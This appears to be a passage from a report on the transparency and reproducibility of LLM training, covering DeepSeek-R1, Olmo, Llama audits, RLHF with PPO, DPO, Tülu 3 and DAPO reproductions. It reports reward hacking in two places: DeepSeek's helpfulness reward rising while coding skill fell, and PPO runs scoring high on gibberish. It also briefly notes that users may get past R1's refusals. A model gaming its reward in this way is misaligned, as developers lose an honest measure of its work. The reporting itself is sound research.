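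R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the team therefore started again from the base model. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues report scores for three intermediate versions, which show what each stage did. Accuracy on the competition was only 59.0 per cent early on, and the later stages brought it back up to 79.8 per cent.

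They also show one way training went wrong. For questions with no checkable answer, such as requests for creative writing, a reward model scored how helpful each response was. As training continued, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to earn higher rewards without getting better at the work. To prevent this, the team used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. A regulator who read this would know to ask other companies how long they train on such rewards, and whether independent scores fall as the rewards rise.

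The paper describes the post-training data in fair detail. The second round of fine-tuning used 804,745 examples, about 49 per cent of them mathematics, 26 per cent code and 22 per cent general tasks, with a little science and logic. The paper explains how the team generated and checked the examples, and includes a few. Another team could use this to build a similar dataset, but could not search the original examples for the source of a behaviour.

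DeepSeek discloses less about pretraining. It says the base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, but doesn't list the sources and their proportions as Ai2 does. The company acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it says it did not add on purpose. It also believes that the base model had already seen a good deal of worked reasoning. Without a breakdown of the data, outsiders cannot tell how much of R1's ability came from reinforcement learning and how much was there before it began.

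Ettinger and colleagues point out that this problem affects RLVR research in general, because the leading open experiments started from models with undisclosed training data. If the base model has already seen the test questions, even meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as real ones. Ai2 released a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, partly so that researchers could study the method without this doubt.

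#### The cost of training R1

The R1 paper resolves conflicting press reports about the number of chips and hours used to train the model. The team trained R1-Zero and then R1 on 64 machines with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, for a total of 512 chips.

| Stage | Chips × hours | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × about 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
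| R1 | 512 × about 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

A report that mentions only 512 chips and 80 hours covers just the last stage and leaves out most of the computation. The paper also gives the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which is slightly inconsistent. Four full days on 512 chips would be roughly 49,000 chip-hours, so the 80-hour figure fits the total better.

The $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek did after it had a base model. Ettinger and colleagues cite a cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, which would bring the total to about twenty times the $294,000. That total still leaves out the team's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used a different type of chip. Those experiments gave DeepSeek the confidence to attempt the full-size run, and anyone following the published method gets some of that confidence without repeating them.

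#### Safety tests

DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when the model runs behind the company's separate risk control system. People who run the downloaded weights on their own machines would need to supply such protection themselves. The company also warns that R1's stronger reasoning can make dangerous instructions more workable if a user gets past its refusals, and that further training can weaken its built-in safeguards.

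These are useful admissions, and peer review seems to have drawn some of them out. Journal reviewers have no legal powers, but DeepSeek wanted their approval and gave them information it had left out of its first paper. The results are still DeepSeek's own, so a regulator would want to repeat the tests, which the open weights make possible.

| | Olmo 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final models and checkpoints from every stage | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs |
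| Pretraining data | Full training mix and the larger pool behind it | General description and total size |
| Post-training data | Full datasets | Types, quantities, methods and examples |
| Code | Code for data processing, training and evaluation | Formulas and procedures in the paper |
| Settings | Given for each stage, with training logs | Main settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
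| Failed runs | Many rejected datasets, some lost time and errors | A case of reward hacking and some weaker intermediate versions |
| Internal tests | Benchmarks by stage and checks for leaked test questions | Benchmarks by stage and safety tests |

### Meta's Llama models

Meta has released the weights of several generations of Llama, but it has disclosed less about them over time. The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an audit by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Among the six large developers covered in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and was in the bottom two with OpenAI in 2025.

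Meta's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index halved between 2024 and 2025, falling by 29 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed the questions and made some of them harder, but this cannot explain a drop of that size, because Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same questions and lost between 2 and 6 points. Meta also prepared its own report for the auditors in both years, so it did not lose points by refusing to take part. The 2025 edition assessed Llama 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Meta most likely disclosed less about that model than about its predecessor.

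Llama's licence also limits what others can do with the weights. Other researchers had used Llama models to rewrite web pages into training text for mathematics, and Ai2 found that this text worked well. Because of the extra licence terms, Ai2 rebuilt the datasets with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also rebuilt a code dataset to allow release under a more permissive licence.

These three copies are a small test of whether a published data recipe is enough. The two mathematics datasets did about as well as the originals. One raised the score on a standard test by 18.5 points, against the original's 16.0, and the other by 8.0, against 7.0. The code dataset raised the score on a programming test by only 5.0 points in the first trial, about half the original's 10.3, but the gain reached 13.5 when 12.5 billion tokens were used instead of 5 billion. So a skilled team could reproduce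 the procedure from its description, though in one case it needed much more of the resulting data to get a similar benefit. The comparison is rough, because the amounts of text also differed for the mathematics datasets.

### Audits across companies

Few open models disclose as much as Olmo. Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable releases in August 2026 for its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It found that none came with the "data recipe" that, in its reading, the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Mozilla's standard is a little unclear, because the ten points of the definition that it prints beside this result concern licences and source code, and none mentions training data. Some open models may still have a public data recipe, since Mozilla itself praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights,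 data and training code. But the check suggests that the best-known open models usually come without the information needed to trace a behaviour to its source.

The Transparency Index covers closed models too. Its auditors award one point for each of 100 indicators that a company satisfies. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, including 20 on data and 9 on computing power. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release, such as usage policies and effects on society. For the December 2025 edition, the auditors contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 prepared their own reports, and the auditors compiled the other six from public information. An AI agent helped with the search, and people checked everything it found.

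In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable models, did poorly, falling in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design.

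The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored low. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Harder questions probably account for some of the remaining drop, but some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computation used for its model, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was among the top three. Companies also became less willing to help, with 30 per cent of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

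A high score does not mean that outsiders could reproduce the model, because many of the points have nothing to do with training. Similarly, DeepSeek scored low even though other teams have learned a great deal about reasoning models from its paper. The Index is more informative about model-specific knowledge. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. None of the 13 companies adequately explained how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, a problem that Ai2 documented in its own data. Without that information, a regulator cannot know how far to trust a company's benchmark scores.

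Commercial customers may have done more than governments to encourage disclosure so far. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored only slightly higher than those that did not, and most of the difference came from disclosures about matters such as usage policies, not training. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics, and suggest that governments consider requiring it. But the Index counts only public information, so a company with a low score may have told a regulator much more in confidence.

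## Reproducing OpenAI's training from human feedback

In September 2020, OpenAI described how it had trained language models to summarise Reddit posts by learning from people's preferences. OpenAI and its rivals later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train general assistants. In March 2024, three and a half years after OpenAI's paper, outsiders published the first open reproduction of one of the study's main findings, that larger models trained this way write better summaries. They had the paper, OpenAI's preference data, some of its code and one of its trained models, so their account shows which details came from the paper and which they had to find elsewhere.

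### How RLHF works

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took models that OpenAI had pretrained and fine-tuned them on Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. They then showed paid labellers pairs of summaries of the same post, many of them written by the models, and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

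The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training tries to reduce a loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

Here *x* is the post, *y*₁ the summary the labeller preferred, *y*₂ the other summary, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward model's score for summary *y*. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers *y*₁. If the preferred summary scores one point higher, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training corrects the reward model more strongly.

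In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the summarising model writes a summary and receives the reward

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)].

π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to summary *y* of post *x*. π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before reinforcement learning began, and β, which OpenAI set to 0.05, controls the size of the penalty for drifting away from that starting model. If each of a summary's 48 tokens became 1.5 times as probable, the logarithm would be about 19.5 and the penalty about one point. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, whose scores would then mean little. Researchers call the average of the logarithm over the model's own summaries the KL divergence.

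OpenAI maximised this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed on simulated robots and video games. It makes tokens that led to a good result more likely and tokens that led to a bad one less likely, but limits how far one round of training can go. For each token *t*, the algorithm calculates

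min(ρₜ*A*ₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ₜ)

and adjusts the weights to raise the average. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the summary at the start of the round. *A*ₜ, the advantage, measures how much better things went after that token than expected. The clip function keeps ρₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2, and min takes the smaller of the two products. If the advantage is 2, the result rises from 2 to 2.4 as ρₜ goes from 1 to 1.2, then stops rising, so the algorithm gains nothing by pushing the token's probability further. On seven robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average score of −0.39 without any limit and 0.82 with ε = 0.2, on a scale where an untrained controller scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

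To calculate the advantage, PPO needs another model, the value model, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come:

*A*ₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = *R*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ.

*R*ₜ is the reward received at token *t*, *V*ₜ is the value model's prediction just before that token, and δₜ is how much the outcome exceeded the prediction at that step. The factor λ, 0.95 at OpenAI, gives later steps less weight. Each token's reward includes its own share of the drift penalty, but the reward model's score is added only at the end. A team using PPO may therefore have to run four large models together. DeepSeek's GRPO removes the value model.

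In 61 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred summaries from OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback, to those written by Reddit users. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries.

### The 2024 reproduction

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated all three stages with Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds, which change things like the order of the data. They used one learning rate, 0.000003, for every stage and size, whereas OpenAI had tried at least seven for fine-tuning and at least seven for reward modelling. Using a single rate made the work easier for others to repeat.

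Larger models wrote better summaries, as they had at OpenAI. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to those by the people who wrote the Reddit posts nearly 80 per cent of the time. Both larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, which came from human judges. The PPO models' summaries were also longer, which may have helped them, but they still beat the fine-tuned models' summaries when Huang and colleagues compared ones of similar length.

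Two runs with the smallest model failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, so with β = 0.05 their average penalties were roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points. Even with these penalties, their total reward was higher than that of the other runs. However, GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time, and some were strings of words run together without spaces. The algorithm had increased the reward as intended, but the reward model was giving high scores to bad text. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same problem in 2020, when heavy training against an early reward model eventually made summaries worse. Huang and colleagues published the checkpoints and logs of their runs, so a regulator's staff could use the failures to practise recognising this problem.

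The three and a half years between the two studies are not a good measure of difficulty, since EleutherAI did not publish Pythia until 2023 and few groups may have tried before then. Huang and colleagues also skipped one of the hardest parts of the original study, collecting human preferences, by downloading the data OpenAI had gathered. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought were poor. For the 2020 study, the team therefore wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest labellers. The labelling took thousands of hours. By the end, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on one set of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The reproduction showed that outsiders could do the training, but did not test whether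 they could collect preferences of the same quality.

### Where the details came from

Huang and colleagues list more than twenty details that someone repeating the work needs to get right. Some were already in OpenAI's paper, which explains, for instance, that the value model starts as a copy of the reward model. A value model that starts from scratch predicts poorly at first, and the summarising model may drift in the wrong direction until those predictions improve.

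Huang and colleagues also missed a detail in the 2020 paper. OpenAI's reinforcement learning used a million summaries, but the training set that Huang and colleagues had contained only 116,722 posts. They made an "educated guess" that OpenAI had gone through those posts about eight and a half times. An appendix to the paper explains that OpenAI used a larger set of 287,790 posts for this stage, because it did not need posts with good summaries. After setting aside 5 per cent for testing, that makes fewer than four passes. Huang and colleagues were right that OpenAI had reused posts, and their reproduction worked even though they had the wrong set.

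OpenAI's code settled how to set the random starting weights of the reward model's new final layer. The paper gives their distribution as *N*(0, 1/(*d* + 1)), where *d* is the width of the network, but the code has a square root, 1/√(*d* + 1). Huang and colleagues call the paper's version a typo, though it may only be a difference in notation. If the second number in the paper's formula is the variance, as in many textbooks, the formula is correct, and the code's value is the matching standard deviation. But common machine learning software takes the standard deviation, so a programmer who copied the paper's formula would make the weights about 45 times too small in a network of width 2,048. The reward model would then start by giving nearly the same score to every summary. Training might correct this, but Stiennon and colleagues found that even the random choice of starting weights affected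 their results, and they trained between three and ten reward models to pick the best.

Another detail, turning off dropout, came from the setup of an earlier OpenAI project and does not appear among the 2020 paper's training settings. Many training programs use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to stop it relying too heavily on any one of them. PPO uses the ratio ρₜ between two calculations of the same token's probability, which should be exactly 1 before the first update. With dropout on, the first calculation might give 0.10 and the second 0.13, making the ratio 1.3. That exceeds the limit of 1.2 even though the model has not changed, so if the advantage is positive, the algorithm learns nothing from that token. Dropout also makes the drift penalty unreliable, for the same reason.

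Huang and colleagues had to work out other details for themselves, including how to handle padding. A language model ends its answer with a special end-of-text token. Training programs also add padding tokens to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length, then ignore the padding when they calculate the loss. Users of newer software often use the same token for both purposes. The program then ignores the end-of-text token too, so the model never learns to stop and keeps adding to its summary.

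This matters even more in reinforcement learning, because the reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token. A summary without that token has an undefined score. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished within 48 tokens, and suspected that OpenAI had given every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1. An earlier OpenAI project had used a similar procedure, and when Huang's team did the same, their models also learned to finish. If a team used this rule after making the padding mistake, most summaries might receive the same −1, leaving the algorithm with little to learn from.

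A program with any of these mistakes can finish without an error message, so an inexperienced team may see only a disappointing model. However, the explanations of what goes wrong rest mostly on reasoning and earlier work, because Huang and colleagues did not test each detail by training a model without it. They did run this test on an optional step that rescales rewards. The step lowered the win rate by making summaries shorter, but the win rate changed little when summaries of similar length were compared.

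OpenAI had left some details out of the paper, while others were in an appendix or became a problem only when outsiders used different tools. Where the paper and code did not give a detail, Huang and colleagues could work backwards from the trained model's behaviour. Nearly all of what they recovered could be written down, and later teams could follow their written account.

### Avoiding PPO

Other researchers found a way to do without PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known mathematical result. For any reward *r*, the model that does best after the drift penalty is

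π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Calculating *Z*(*x*) is impractical because there are too many possible answers. But solving the equation for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*),

and the reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that a team can apply directly to the language model:

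loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*₁ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)]).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs no reward model, value model or newly written answers during training. On the same Reddit task, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time, while PPO's beat them 57 per cent of the time. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a publicly available dialogue model that others had trained with PPO, and could not get it to do better than the base model. That is only one model, but it suggests that PPO could easily go wrong when outsiders used it.

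DPO lowered the skill needed to train models from human feedback, but skilled teams still had an advantage. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the methods on identical data and found PPO better by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, though 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Teams using DPO can also choose the wrong settings. In one set of trials at Ai2, a variant of DPO raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3 with the best settings and lowered it to 46.8 with the worst.

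### Tülu 3

Those trials were part of *Tülu 3*, Ai2's attempt to do better than Meta at post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) first collected prompts, removed those that overlapped with their tests, and fine-tuned the models on about 939,000 examples. They then used DPO on roughly 270,000 to 330,000 pairs of answers, depending on model size. Finally, they applied RLVR, a name they coined, to about 30,000 mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check.

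GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preferences for the DPO stage by rating answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Ai2 therefore did not have to manage human labellers, as OpenAI had, but an OpenAI model's judgments shaped the result. Ai2 did not depend on OpenAI for this, since it got almost the same scores in a trial with Meta's largest Llama model as the judge.

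| Parameters | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR | Meta's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

The scores are averages over Ai2's tests, with a slightly different set for the largest model. Tülu 3 beat Meta's version at every size, although Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 scored 66.5, better than the smallest Tülu. At 70 billion parameters, most of the lead over Meta came from a set of safety tests, where Tülu scored 88.3 to Meta's 76.5, and from a comparison of chat answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, where it scored 49.8 to 33.4. On the other ten tests, Meta's version was slightly ahead, averaging 78.0 to 77.7. Ai2 also used these tests to guide its decisions. Changing only the random seed moved the fine-tuned model's average between 70.0 and 72.6, a wider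 range than the final lead of 2.1 points. It is safer to conclude that Ai2 matched Meta than that it clearly did better.

Even that was a considerable achievement for a non-profit institute, and it still involved skill with PPO. Ai2 preferred DPO for the preference stage because, in a comparison, DPO took 4 hours on one machine, while PPO, without much tuning, took 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower. For RLVR, however, the team used PPO and adopted several of the details that Huang and colleagues had recovered, including switching off dropout and penalising unfinished answers. Shengyi Huang, who had led the reproduction, was also a core member of the Tülu team, so this case doesn't show how much Ai2 learned from the written details and how much from working with someone who had discovered them.

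The team also ran into a new problem of the same kind. Early models trained with its own code did worse than models trained elsewhere, and the team traced the difference largely to a widely used software library. When the library split a batch into smaller parts, it averaged the loss within each part first. This weighted examples equally when it should have weighted tokens equally. Lambert and colleagues report that they fixed this by adding up the losses instead of averaging them.

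They released the models from each stage, the reward model, the datasets, and the code for training and testing. When they checked a popular public ranking of chat models in November 2024, none of the top 50 had released its post-training data. Their release also made the work affordable for a public body to repeat. For the smallest model, the final DPO run, the reward model training and the final RLVR run took about 670 chip-hours in total, which would cost roughly $1,300 at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes fine-tuning and all the experiments behind the recipe.

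It would learn how to produce a model about as good as Meta's, but not how Meta produced its own, because Ai2 used different data and its own sequence of steps. Ai2 also did not have to reproduce Meta's pretraining.

### Open post-training in 2025 and 2026

The methods of 2020 are now standard teaching material. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers RLHF and DPO, including the difficulty of training a reliable reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews the many variants of DPO. Researchers are still changing PPO, for example by replacing its limit on updates in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). Regulators' staff have plenty of material for learning how RLHF works, including code they can run.

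It is much less clear how closely this material matches what leading developers do today. Huang and colleagues chose summarisation because OpenAI's later work on general assistants had proved hard to reproduce. A judge can check a summary of 48 tokens quickly but may struggle with 800 lines of code, and longer answers slow every experiment. Their success is good evidence that outsiders can recover an old method on a small task when they have the data and a working model to compare with, but weak evidence about training models to carry out long tasks with software tools, for which developers may publish neither.

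Nathan Lambert, who organised Tülu 3, thinks fully open post-training recipes are as far behind the newest methods as they have ever been, and that the gap is still growing. In *Farewell Ai2*, a 2026 Interconnects post on leaving the institute, he points to developers' rapid progress with agents and with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker one's own answers. He also admits that Ai2 reacted too slowly to reasoning models, even though it had done similar training for Tülu 3. Olmo 3, released a year after Tülu 3, kept the same sequence of stages.

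Lambert's view deserves serious consideration because few people have built more of these recipes in public, but it is an impression based on the pace of releases, not a measurement. If he is right, open post-training fits the structural pattern, since outsiders have mastered the earlier methods while developers have moved on to newer ones. Lambert does not think this has to continue, and says he would like to close the gap himself.

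## Reproducing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training

The first open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work took three and a half years to appear, but outsiders needed less than two months to reproduce part of DeepSeek's work on reasoning models. DeepSeek posted the first version of its R1 paper on 22 January 2025. On 17 March, a team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published a recipe that did slightly better than one of the experiments in that paper. The team's first attempt had fallen well short, and its record of what it then changed gives a rough idea of what DeepSeek's description lacked.

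### How GRPO works

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit on updates but drops the value model. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When every answer is right, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question even if one answer was much better reasoned than the others.

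The software uses these advantages to adjust the weights so as to raise

(1 ÷ *G*) Σᵢ (1 ÷ *L*ᵢ) Σₜ [min(ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*ᵢₜ].

*L*ᵢ is the length of answer *i* in tokens, ρᵢₜ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of its token *t*, and *D*ᵢₜ measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. All the tokens in an answer have the same advantage, because the program scores only the final result.

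The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave no values for ε or β. Its formula also used one ratio for each whole answer and did not show how to average over tokens, so readers had to look that up in an earlier DeepSeek paper.

### The DAPO study

In *DAPO* (2025), the ByteDance and Tsinghua team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to the same model in a side experiment, and the trained model scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. The team's first run with GRPO scored 30 per cent. The team then added five fixes one at a time, keeping each one as it added the next.

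| Recipe | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, first attempt | 30 | |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| + penalise long answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42 | +1 |
| + replace questions that teach nothing | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's experiment | 47 | |

The first fix deals with answers cut off at the maximum length. The team had been scoring these as failures, which could penalize sound reasoning that ran out of space. Excluding them from the calculation made training more stable and added six points.

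The second fix changes how far one round of training can raise a token's probability. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token that starts at 0.01 can gain from training only until it reaches 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Training therefore quickly strengthens what the model already tends to write, but hardly strengthens an unusual step that led to a right answer. The team saw the model's answers to the same question become nearly identical, which leaves GRPO with little to compare.

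To prevent this, the team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2, since loosening the lower one would let training push rare tokens down to zero. The unlikely token can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one round. These increases compound, so reaching 0.5 would take 16 rounds at the new limit, compared with 22 at the old one.

The third fix penalizes answers as they approach the length limit. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens receives no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows steadily to one point at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

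The fourth fix replaces the averaging within each answer with an average over all tokens. Under the original formula, a token in a 10,000-token answer counts for a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so the model learns little from each step of a long, good solution and is barely penalized for long stretches of gibberish. The change added only one point, but the team kept it because it made training more stable. Ai2 had run into a similar problem in the Tülu 3 code.

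The last fix deals with groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. As the model improves, it gets more questions right every time, so it learns from fewer questions in each batch and the updates become noisier. The team kept generating answers until it had a full batch of questions with mixed results. Each step required more answers, but training took fewer steps, and the total time hardly changed.

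Beyond what the table covers, the team dropped the drift penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason has to move a long way from its starting point. It also rewrote its training questions so that every answer was a whole number, because a program can easily misread a formula and reward the wrong answer. A question with the answer 11 − 2√6, for example, became one that asks for the sum of 11, 2 and 6, which is 19. The team released the resulting 17,000 questions with its code.

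Reproducing the training still required judgment. *DAPO* reports that small changes in data or settings could lead to large differences in results, and that well-founded expectations about a change were often wrong. The team therefore tracked answer length, reward and the spread of the model's probabilities throughout each run. The final reward on the training questions often correlated only weakly with accuracy on other questions.

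### How close DAPO came to DeepSeek's method

DAPO reproduced a side experiment from *DeepSeek-R1* rather than R1 itself. In the first version of that paper, R1 scored 79.8 on the same competition and R1-Zero scored 71.0. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the Qwen model. DAPO also trained on mathematics alone, without the later stages that made R1's output readable and the model useful for other tasks.

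The size of each gain in the table depends on the order in which the fixes were added. Ignoring unfinished answers came first, when there was most room to improve, and replacing uninformative questions came last, when the model was already answering many questions correctly every time. In another order, the same fixes might have reached the same total with quite different individual gains, so the table is weak evidence about which missing detail mattered most.

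The DAPO team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper. DeepSeek's later, expanded version partly supports this. It credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large clipping limit that improved GRPO, and it says DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference model in the drift penalty with a recent copy of the model in training. DeepSeek had therefore dealt with two of the problems that the DAPO team had to solve, although in somewhat different ways. It is unclear whether DeepSeek also used anything like the DAPO team's other fixes.

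ByteDance was well placed to find them. Five members of the DAPO team had helped write verl, the training software it used, and five had just published a study of why PPO fails on long reasoning. Training took a great deal of computing power, because in each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions, or 8,192 answers of up to 20,480 tokens each. The reproduction shows what an experienced rival can do in 54 days, though ByteDance may have had a head start, since some of this work probably began before R1 came out.

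### Other reproductions in the first hundred days

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed other groups' attempts to reproduce the training and found five that scored higher than DeepSeek's experiment from the same base model.

| Recipe | Reinforcement learning method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's experiment | The approach used for R1-Zero | 47.0 |
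| Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO | 48.1 |
| VC-PPO | PPO with a corrected value model | 48.8 |
| DAPO | GRPO with the changes above | 50.0 |
| SRPO | Mathematics first, then code | 50.0 |
| VAPO | PPO with ideas from VC-PPO and DAPO | 60.4 |

The teams reported these scores themselves, and the five are not independent. Everyone who wrote VC-PPO also worked on DAPO, and VAPO built on both. But Open-Reasoner-Zero came from another Chinese company, StepFun, and used ordinary PPO with a reward only for correct answers. GRPO was evidently not essential, though DeepSeek had described it more fully than any other part of the method.

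VC-PPO shows how an old recipe can fail on a new task. PPO gives distant rewards less weight when its λ setting is below 1. With OpenAI's value of 0.95, the final score still carried about 9 per cent of its weight at the first token of a 48-token summary, but it carries practically none a thousand tokens from the end of a reasoning answer. VC-PPO therefore trains the value model with λ = 1. DeepSeek's expanded paper similarly reported that PPO did much worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 but nearly as well with λ at 1. Two companies had thus found the same problem, which anyone can now avoid by changing one number.

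Many groups took the easier route of training on R1's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek had done this with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 72.6, far above the 47 it reached with reinforcement learning. Outsiders soon matched that score. Zhang and colleagues list 72.7 for AM, which used 1.4 million examples, and 73.0 for Light-R1, which used fewer than 80,000. Distillation passes on R1's ability without showing how DeepSeek produced it, and it works only if the original model is available to generate the answers.

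Open-R1, run by the company Hugging Face, set out to reproduce the whole process in public. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's plan in three steps: copy DeepSeek's distilled models, reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and combine the two in the full sequence of stages. For the first step, Hugging Face collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. A program checked most of the solutions, and one of Meta's Llama models judged another 12 per cent. Training on a selection of 94,000 problems worked better than training on all of them, perhaps because the rest were easier.

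According to Zhang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on this data scored 36.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5 for DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. So even copying a model from its outputs did not immediately give the same result. The dataset was still useful to others. StepFun trained Open-Reasoner-Zero on 129,000 examples, 72,000 of which came mostly from this dataset.

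Much smaller reproductions cost very little. Ji and colleagues describe TinyZero, in which Berkeley researchers spent less than $30 on computing to train a 3-billion-parameter model that began to correct its own mistakes in arithmetic and logic puzzles. A group at Fudan University wrote the core of GRPO in 300 lines of code. These projects reproduce the kind of behaviour DeepSeek reported, but in models far less capable than R1.

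### A re-test of the claimed gains

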